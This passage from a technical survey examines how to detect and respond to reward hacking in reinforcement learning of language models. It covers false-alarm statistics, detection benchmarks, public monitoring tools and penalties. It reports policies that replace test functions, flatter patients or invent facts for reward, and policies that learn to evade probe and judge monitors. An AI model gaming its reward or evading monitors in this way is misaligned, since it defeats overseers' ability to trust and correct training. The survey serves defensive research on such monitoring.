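| Shihab and colleagues, six detectors | 21% | 82% | 6.1% | 78% | 12% |
| Akter and colleagues, with stress test | 17% | 79% | 6.2% | 74% | 11% |
| The same, with stricter rules for rewriting | 17% | 71% | 3.1% | 80% | 19% |
| Quan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | about 50% | 89% | 2.2% | 98% | 29% |

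The false-alarm rate in the first row follows from the other published figures. Recall and precision in the last row follow from the model's accuracy of 93.4% if half the cases were exploits, which is roughly how the researchers built the dataset. If 1% of cases were exploits, none of these checks would have a precision above 30%. METR found an even lower rate of exploits, 0.7%, for o3 on HCAST.

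### Testing the same run thousands of times

Repeated testing adds false alarms. If an engineer tests 20 statistics at each of 1,000 steps, and each test has a one-in-a-thousand false-alarm rate, a run with no exploits will produce about 20 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the run at 5%, each of the 20,000 tests must use a p-value threshold of 0.05 / 20,000, or 2.5 in a million. For a normally distributed statistic, this moves the upper limit from 3.1 to about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the check will miss more small changes.

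A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (its rank / m) × acceptable share of false flags

The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that falls within its limit, then flags that result and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, the others are large, and the acceptable share of false alarms among flagged results is 10%. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the method flags three results. Bonferroni with a 10% risk of any false alarm would flag only the two below 0.005.

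Successive training steps are correlated, however. The policy at step 501 is almost the same as at step 500, so a harmless fluctuation can last for many steps. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.8 and fades at a constant rate, an average over 100 steps is only about as precise as an average over 11 independent ones. Moving averages add to the correlation, since two successive 100-step averages share 99 values.

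This dependence makes false alarms arrive in bursts, so one run may have none and another may have dozens, though the expected total is still 20. Bonferroni still works but is stricter than necessary. Tests that add up evidence are affected more, because they count a lingering fluctuation again at every step. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring steps, the CUSUM from the earlier example would raise false alarms more than ten times as often.

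### Comparing whole policies in 2022

An early benchmark tested whether a check could identify a bad policy, rather than a bad individual rollout. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks to control simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID and a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and to play an Atari game. They created nine flawed rewards and trained policies of different sizes, with the largest in each setting 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

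Larger policies tended to earn more proxy reward, but in five of the nine settings the true reward fell. In four of those five, it fell sharply once policies passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the reward measured average speed, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller policies let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars. The average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the average journey took longer because the stopped cars never got anywhere. Measurements from the smaller policies would have given little warning of this change.

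Pan and colleagues then built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector receives a trusted policy with acceptable behaviour and has to decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their own detectors worked in three steps:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulation, five times for traffic and 32 times for COVID.
2. At regular intervals, compute the probabilities that the unknown policy and the trusted policy assign to each action in the same situation, and measure the distance between the two distributions.
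3. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The paper measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which it defines as ½ Σ (√p − √q)² for action probabilities p and q. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
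|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

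Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors based on the mean did worst on tasks where the one based on the range did well, possibly because some problematic policies acted like the trusted policy most of the time and very differently at a few moments. Averaging would dilute those brief differences. An engineer without labels would not have known which detector to choose.

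The numbers are also less precise than they look, because the benchmark contains only 74 policies. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs to rank. Each acceptable policy appears in a third of those pairs, so moving one of them from one end of the ranking to the other could change the AUROC by 33 points. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score that each detector could reach at any threshold. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task, the same score a detector would get by calling all ten policies problematic.

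One of the three researchers labelled the policies based on their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The detectors measure only how different a policy is, so a policy that found a much better way to manage traffic would also score high.

### What later benchmarks have added

Later benchmarks contain many more cases, mostly from language models, and usually test detection on individual attempts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 human-verified coding attempts with exploits in 54 categories. A detector can classify each attempt alone or look for outliers in a group. Quan and colleagues report that detection improved when detectors were given contrasting attempts together.

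*EvilGenie* (2025) manually reviewed every case that an LLM or an automated test had flagged, so a person confirmed each false alarm. It assumed that the unflagged cases were harmless, so its count of exploits is a lower limit. It also found that honest programs can fail hidden tests and exploits can pass them.

The way researchers find exploits can also bias tests in favour of certain checks. METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset drawn from 10,919 attempts at software and research tasks. METR found the unprompted exploits through unusual scores, keyword searches and manual review. A score check tested on this dataset will tend to look more accurate than it is, because METR was less likely to label exploits with ordinary scores and wording.

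RH-Detect combines eleven datasets and shows how much a threshold can depend on the detector and the data. Six models rated each case from 0 to 100 under the same instructions. At a common threshold of 50, their false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano had the highest rate. Its AUROC was 81.7% over all the cases but averaged 85.7% within individual datasets, which suggests that its ratings needed different thresholds for different datasets.

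MALT and TRACE contain long attempts with many actions. The four strongest models with results on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these two than on the others, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the tasks, types of exploit and labelling methods also differed, so length may not be the cause.

These benchmarks don't give a false-alarm rate for whole training runs. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated one by simulating 200 jobs on shared processors, 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score on a held-out test rose and then fell as exploitation took over. In the rest, the score rose throughout, apart from noise.

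| Rule for stopping a run | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score falls twice in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every run at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run, so it could not separate them. The held-out score separated them much better, but the simulation made this easy because the score declined only in the exploiting runs. Real scores often plateau, and if six evaluations on a plateau differ only by independent noise, the chance of at least two falls in a row is about 52%. In the simulation, waiting for four falls removed nearly all the alarms, including correct ones, because a run rarely had that many evaluations left after its peak.

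### Calibrating on runs without the loophole

The most direct way to measure a check's false alarm rate is to run it where no exploit exists. An engineer can close a known loophole, train with otherwise identical settings, and record the statistic's highest value in each run. If the next harmless run is no different from these control runs, its highest value is equally likely to take any place when ranked with theirs. With 19 control runs, it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding them all.

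This procedure needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or the correlation between steps, because every control run contains both. It also works for 20 statistics at once if the engineer puts them on a common scale and treats the most extreme one at each step as a single statistic. However, a low false-alarm rate requires many control runs. With only four, using the largest value as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 20% per run.

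Closing the loophole also requires knowing what it is. When it is unknown, the best substitute is an earlier run whose outputs people have audited, though that run may contain exploits the auditors missed. Wang and colleagues had two CHERRL runs in which no exploitation emerged, which would have made good controls for their detectors.

Repeated runs with different random seeds also show how much the onset, the step at which exploits begin to dominate, varies. Deng and colleagues ran each recipe ten times and judged their simulator partly on its estimate of the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which exploits would dominate a fifth of the runs. The error measure for this percentile penalises a late estimate four times as heavily as one that is early by the same amount. An engineer could schedule the first close review before the estimated 20th percentile instead of waiting for the typical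 onset.

Many teams can do only one run, so they calibrate on the start of it. Akter and colleagues set the limit for their correlation tracker at two standard deviations above the mean of a calibration phase. If values are normally distributed with a known mean and standard deviation, 2.3% of harmless measurements exceed such a limit. But if both are estimated from five measurements, the next harmless measurement has about a 7% chance of exceeding it. An exploit that begins during calibration also becomes part of the baseline.

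A limit that follows the recent trend avoids alarms about ordinary progress, but it can also miss a steady climb. Suppose a check compares each value with the mean and standard deviation of the previous 100 steps. If the statistic rises by a constant amount per step, with no noise, the current value is always about 50 steps' growth above the mean, and the standard deviation is about 29 steps' growth. The current value is therefore about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, however steep the climb, so a three-sigma limit never raises an alarm.

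Control runs provide a better trend for comparison. If their answers at step 300 average 600 tokens, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs, then an average of 800 in the monitored run is five standard deviations above the control average. An average of 620 is normal, even if the model's answers averaged 200 tokens at the start of training.

The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise their detectors' precision from 78% to between 85% and 90% but lower recall from 82% to between 65% and 70%. At an exploit rate of 1%, even the stricter threshold would give a precision of about 20%.

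### When two checks are better than one

Requiring two checks to agree can remove most of the false alarms. If two checks each have 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, like the one at the start, and their errors are independent, both will flag 81% of the exploits but only 0.25% of the harmless rollouts. When 1% of rollouts are exploits, this raises precision from 15% to 77%.

If both checks measure the same thing, the second adds nothing and precision stays at 15%. Partial overlap can also limit the gain. If the second check flags 60% of the harmless rollouts that the first one flags, and both flag 85% of the exploits, precision rises to only 22%. The gain depends on how often both checks flag the same harmless rollouts, which an engineer can measure in the control runs.

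Many statistics in a training log summarize the same numbers in different ways, such as the average reward and the share of rollouts at the maximum when scores are pass/fail. The KL divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length, so padding can set off both the KL and length checks. In Polynomaly, the mean Jensen–Shannon and mean Hellinger detectors had the same AUROC on three of the five tasks.

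A second check is more useful when its false alarms have different causes from those of the first. Better reasoning could produce both longer answers and a rising reward, so checks for these could both raise false alarms for the same reason. But better reasoning is not a good explanation for a score that stays high when the answer contains only padding.

Requiring detectors to agree also lowers recall, sometimes by a lot. In METR's comparison on RE-Bench, its score check and LLM monitor agreed on only two of the five known exploits. Requiring agreement would have spared reviewers many false alarms but missed the other three exploits.

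Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors, and the combination's accuracy depended heavily on the true reward, which an ordinary training record lacks. The two detectors that compared the proxy reward with the true reward had AUROCs of 84.7% and 82.1%. Another, which looked for anomalies in ten reward statistics, such as the variance, the trend and the number of sudden changes, had the lowest AUROC of the six, at 76.3%. Removing either of the first two lowered the combined F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing the anomaly detector lowered it only to 0.79.

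The labels limit this evidence too. Experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and the published accuracy figures come from that subset. The researchers labelled the rest with their own detectors, counting an episode as an exploit if at least three flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular.

### What public monitoring tools compute

Several public tools turn such statistics into alarms. The open-source library rlwatch monitors a GRPO or PPO run and sends a message when a statistic crosses a limit. The table shows its main defaults, from rlwatch's *Detectors* and *Configuration*. Entropy measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are.

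| Statistic | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Entropy | below 1.0 for 50 steps in a row |
| KL divergence | more than 3 standard deviations above the mean of the last 100 steps |
| Variance of rewards | more than 3 times an early baseline |
| Shape of the reward distribution | dip test with p below 0.05 |
| Average reward | moves in one direction for 50 steps in a row, by more than 0.1 in total |
| Spread of advantages | more than 3 times the recent baseline |
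| Size of the gradient | more than 3 standard deviations above an early baseline |

The KL check uses a type of moving baseline that never triggers an alarm during a steady climb. According to the documentation, this baseline "silently follows slow drift", and a fixed baseline is available as an option.

rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* describes a 50-step warm-up for the variance check, with the baseline set by the next 20 steps. The earliest CHERRL exploit began at step 68, so its first steps would have become part of that baseline. The alarm threshold, three times the baseline variance, also suits some rewards poorly. The variance of pass/fail scores cannot exceed 0.25, so it can triple only if the initial pass rate is below about 9% or above 91%. For a policy that starts at 5%, the alarm goes off when the pass rate reaches about 17%, whether through learning or an exploit. In the earlier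 example of an exploit with a half-point bonus, the variance never exceeds 2.6 times its starting value, so the check would miss the exploit.

The dip test runs at every step on up to 200 recent scores. For scores spread evenly over a range, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 48 false positives in 950 steps if each step brought 200 new scores. Distributions with a single peak produce far fewer. Pass/fail scores would set off the alarm at almost any pass rate between 10% and 90%.

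To limit messages, the tool doesn't repeat a warning from the same detector within 100 steps. This makes false alarms less annoying, but the underlying test still produces them just as often. It can also hide a real warning, because an exploit can take over in far fewer than 100 steps, as the word bias on HealthBench did. More serious alerts can still get through.

According to rlwatch's *Reward mean drift*, the check on the average reward cannot distinguish exploitation from learning. It would also rarely go off, because it requires the average to rise 50 times in a row. If the batch mean has a standard deviation of 0.02 between steps, it would have to climb by about 0.06 per step to have an even chance of doing so. That adds up to a rise of about 3, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rule can only work on a smoothed average.

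The announcement of rlwatch demonstrates it on an artificial training log and a short GPT-2 run, and entropy collapses in both. The documentation gives no recall or false-alarm rate for reward exploitation.

Von Csefalvay offers rules of thumb for comparing the model with its behaviour before reinforcement learning. He recommends investigating if the average answer length changes by more than 30% or its variance by more than 50%, and his sample code prints a warning when the average length halves or doubles. In the 2023 experiments with Llama 7B, answers on the Stack Exchange task grew by 27%, just under the 30% limit, although length accounted for nearly half the gain in reward. His code also warns when the KL divergence exceeds 0.5, but how strict that limit is depends heavily on whether the software reports the divergence per answer or per token.

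*Monitoring RFT training*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, recommends the simpler approach of watching the average reward, the shares of high, medium and low rewards, and the gap between training and validation rewards. The gap can reveal that a policy has memorised its training questions. But if the same evaluator scores both sets, an exploit that works on new questions raises both rewards and leaves no gap.

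One public tool, the small classifier RewardHackWatch, does have published test results, but it examines a model's reasoning and code instead of training statistics. Its developer reports 89.7% precision, 84.2% recall and 99.3% accuracy. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the developer set the threshold for an exploit rate of 3.6%, and at that rate a classifier that never flagged anything would be about 96% accurate. The developer also reports an F1 score of 89.7%, but the precision and recall imply 86.9%.

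The test set in the RewardHackWatch model card has 1,077 attempts from MALT, which also supplied the training examples. At a rate of 3.6%, about 39 would be exploits, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 92%, even on similar data. The classifier found none of the exploits that replace part of a program with a fake version for testing, which the developer attributes to a lack of examples. The card advises users to recalibrate the threshold if exploits are more or less common in their own data, but they would need labelled examples to know how common exploits are.

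## What should follow an alarm, and do the checks survive being trained against?

An alarm shows only that something in the training record has changed. Engineers can respond by reading outputs, which doesn't affect the run, or by intervening in it, even to the point of changing the reward. Stronger interventions can suppress an exploit while training continues, but they do more harm if the alarm was false, and some make the check less trustworthy.

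Much of the evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose rewards each had a known flaw.

| Task | Reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the test function |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
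| Short biographies | Points for correctness, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

They ran each set-up ten times with the data in a different order and tested two kinds of monitor, probes and LLM judges. For comparison, they trained the model without the loophole, with the loophole but no monitor, and with artificial monitors made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. All ten unmonitored programming runs ended in exploitation.

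### Reading the flagged outputs

If the alarm was false, the only loss is the time spent reading outputs. The flagged outputs need to be read alongside a random sample from the same steps, and ideally some outputs from a trusted run. Without these, the reader can see which features the flagged outputs share but not how common those features are elsewhere.

Wong and colleagues automated part of this comparison. A language model read rollouts from around the time exploitation took over, along with a control set, and suggested features that might distinguish the exploits. Another model then looked for each feature in a larger sample. In runs with a judge as the monitor, about 82% of exploits lacked the mark that closes a block of code, but so did 85% of outputs from runs without the loophole, so the missing mark didn't help identify exploits. One feature of the exploits' test code was more useful,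 since it appeared in a fifth of the exploits and practically none of the loophole-free outputs.

A random sample of the unflagged rollouts also gives an estimate of how many exploits the check missed. Suppose a check flags 20 of 512 rollouts, and a reader finds 3 exploits among 30 chosen at random from the other 492. That suggests the check missed about 49 exploits, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 10 to 130.

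The main drawback is delay, because an exploit can spread as fast as the word bias on HealthBench did. An engineer may want to pause the run while people read the outputs.

### Stopping the run or going back

Stopping training limits the damage even if nobody understands the exploit yet. EvalStop, a rule that Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation, automates this for many training jobs that share processors. When a job's score on a held-out test falls twice in a row, EvalStop ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the checkpoint with the best score.

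In the main simulation, with an evaluation after every 15% of training, the rule cut the processor time spent on jobs past their peak by 22% and the average completion time by 9%. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because few runs had two evaluations left after their peak.

EvalStop's published false-alarm rate of 1.5% probably understates how often it stops healthy RLHF runs. A rival rule that stopped every RLHF run had a false-alarm rate of only 64.5%, so the calculation evidently includes other kinds of job that the rival never stopped. If all of EvalStop's false alarms were on healthy RLHF runs, it stopped about 2.3% of them. Noise in the evaluation scores is a bigger problem. When Zhang and colleagues raised the scores' standard deviation to 0.05, precision fell from 98% to 91% and recall from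 99% to 89%. At 0.12, precision was 81% and recall was 70%. They have not yet tested the rule on records of real training runs.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also proposes stopping training early when its measure of the share of outliers rises. This doesn't need a held-out test, but it relies on exploits being outliers.

A checkpoint from before the alarm may already contain the exploit. If the log-odds of an output using the exploit grow by 0.1 per step, as they did for the word bias, then 12% of outputs already use it 20 steps before it reaches half of them, and fewer than 1% use it 50 steps before. Returning to an earlier checkpoint also leaves the incentive in place, so a policy that resumes training with the same evaluator may well learn the exploit again.

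### Repairing the evaluator

Repairing the reward removes the incentive to exploit it. The biography task shows how much a repair can achieve, because its flaw was a single number, the double weight on detail. The table shows average scores on test prompts, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
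| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Correctness more than doubled with equal weights, but even the best monitor recovered only part of that gain with the flawed weights. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring doesn't replace careful design of the task and its reward.

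Few flaws are this easy to fix. An engineer has to find the flaw first, and a repair may leave others or introduce new ones. The repair also changes what the scores mean, so the old control runs are no longer a valid baseline and the thresholds need recalibrating.

Switching to easier problems can help when the flaw is unknown. All ten unmonitored runs exploited the tests on programming problems where the untrained model's success rate was 20%, but only six of ten did on an easier set where it was 49%. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. This is probably because honest answers earned rewards more often. Doubling the runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some exploitation rather than just delayed it.

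### Dropping the flagged outputs

The software can also leave flagged rollouts out of the update. They then don't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation, and the policy learns nothing from their scores. A false alarm therefore discards a legitimate rollout without penalizing it.

Missed exploits are a bigger problem. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are exploits that earn 1, and the other 12 fail and earn 0. Each exploit has an advantage of about 1.7. If the check catches three and the software drops them, the fourth is the only one of the remaining 13 rollouts that earns 1, and its advantage doubles to about 3.5. Exploits get half as much total reinforcement as before, but all of it goes to the kind that the check misses.

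Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every exploit in the programming task, 4 of 10 runs still ended in exploitation. Their definition counted a rollout as an exploit only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. Rollouts that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in training and received the full reward, so test replacement kept spreading. A broader check would have caught more of these rollouts but also raised more false alarms.

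### Penalising what the check flags

A penalty keeps the flagged rollouts in the update and lowers their scores:

new reward = evaluator's score − penalty × check's verdict

The verdict is 1 for a flagged rollout and 0 otherwise. Flagged rollouts now tend to score below the group average, so training makes them less likely. This is more direct than dropping them, but it makes the check part of the reward. The policy can then increase its reward by giving up the exploit or by exploiting in a way the check doesn't flag, and the check stops flagging its rollouts in either case.

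Wong and colleagues' programming rewards show when honest work pays. An exploit earns 3.5 points, and the standard penalty is 3. When exploitation took over, the policy could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest attempts, the average rewards are

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25

exploit = 3.5 − 3 × recall

At 90% recall, an exploit earns 0.8 on average, which is less than honest work earns, but below 75% recall it earns more. A penalty can therefore work at first, then fail once the policy finds a version of the exploit that the monitor catches less often. Doubling the penalty to 6 would lower the break-even recall to about 43%, but honest work would lose twice as much to false alarms.

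### When the policy learns to satisfy the monitor

Most of the penalised programming runs still ended in exploitation with the first probe and judge that Wong and colleagues tried. The artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even though the probe and judge were often at least as accurate before training. The artificial monitors' errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn.

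The real monitors' errors did have patterns. In the probe runs, the policy first moved towards exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Later, its internal activations also changed, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Evasion may not explain every failure, though. Before training, the probe caught only 51% of exploits in a test on this task, which by the calculation above was too few for honesty to earn more reward than exploiting.

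Heavier penalties suppressed exploitation better but put more pressure on the monitor. In the harshest set-up, which combined a double penalty with one that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the monitor didn't flag.

In one run with a penalty, the probe became much worse at recognising exploits, even though the policy never produced any. The probe had a low threshold and flagged about 60% of outputs at the start, but almost none by step 400. When Wong and colleagues tested it on stored exploits from other runs, its recall had dropped from 89% before training to 48% afterwards. The policy had apparently changed its activations to avoid penalties for harmless outputs, which also made real exploits harder for the probe to detect. This is only one run, but neither its outputs nor its falling number of flags would have revealed the problem.

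These monitors were probes and LLM judges, so any lesson for length counts or score distributions is an inference. A word count doesn't depend on the model's activations, so training can't make it inaccurate as it can a probe, but the count can stop being informative. If a judge overrates answers that look thorough, and engineers penalise length, the policy might get the same undeserved credit from headings or a more confident tone. The word count would then return to normal while the exploit continued in another form.

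### Penalties that helped

Training against a check doesn't always ruin it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* subtracts a multiple of an output's Mahalanobis distance from the reference distribution:

new reward = reward − γ × distance

With γ at 0.1, an output with a reward of 5 and a distance of 30 scores 2.0 after the penalty, while one with a reward of 4 and a distance of 11 scores 2.9. The penalty discourages strange outputs even if the reward model overrates them.

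The researchers compared policies trained with and without this penalty on four models, always using InfoRM as the reward model. On prompts that invite harmful answers, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy in 35% to 44% of comparisons and the unpenalised one in 16% to 20%, with ties in the rest. The gap was smaller on ordinary requests, where the penalised policy won 26% to 32% of comparisons and lost 19% to 28%. The policy trained with this penalty also beat one trained with the usual KL penalty, especially on ordinary requests, where it won 51% to 62% of comparisons and lost 13% to 17%.

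These preferences are better evidence than the low share of outliers in the penalised runs, because that share depends on the same distance that the penalty reduces. GPT-4 also labelled fewer outputs as exploits, but its labels covered only conspicuous failures such as repetition. Both the penalty and these labels could miss an exploit that stayed close to the reference outputs. The penalty also discourages good answers that are unlike any reference output, which could seriously hinder a model learning a new way to reason.

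Wong and colleagues also got better results after they lowered their monitors' thresholds to catch more exploits, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or dropped outputs that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. On medical questions, both kinds of monitor then reduced exploitation by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of runs without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. On biographies, the improved judge reduced exploitation by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

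*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier paper from the same project, reported that its best interventions on the programming and medical tasks matched training without the loophole and caused no significant increase in exploitation. In the later study, however, no intervention fully prevented exploitation without lowering performance.

The Qwen Team's penalty for suspicious behaviour also helped, as did the length adjustment by Li and colleagues. The evidence for the length adjustment is stronger because it comes from separate tests, while the Qwen Team measured success with the same monitor that set the penalty.

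### Keeping some checks out of training

Training directly pushes a policy to satisfy a check only if the check affects the reward. If engineers penalise what one check flags and keep another check out of training, a difference between their results can show that the exploit has changed form.

The held-out check should have different weaknesses from those of the check used in training. Wong and colleagues tested this with three runs in which the policy trained against one judge, whose accuracy on the policy's outputs fell by 43%. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in those runs. The policy had apparently learned to exploit weaknesses that all four shared. A test of whether the answer still works under changed conditions, or a small human audit, would probably be a better safeguard than another judge with the same instructions.

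Stored exploits are useful for testing probes, as the drop from 89% to 48% shows. They can't reveal the same problem in a judge that reads only text, because a fixed judge will give the same texts similar scores throughout training. Testing such a judge requires fresh outputs with reliable labels.

Engineers can also make a held-out check less reliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose six checkpoints are equally good, and each evaluation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the six scores will be about 0.025 too high on average. A rule like EvalStop can reasonably use such scores to pick a checkpoint, but a fresh test gives a less biased estimate of that checkpoint's quality.
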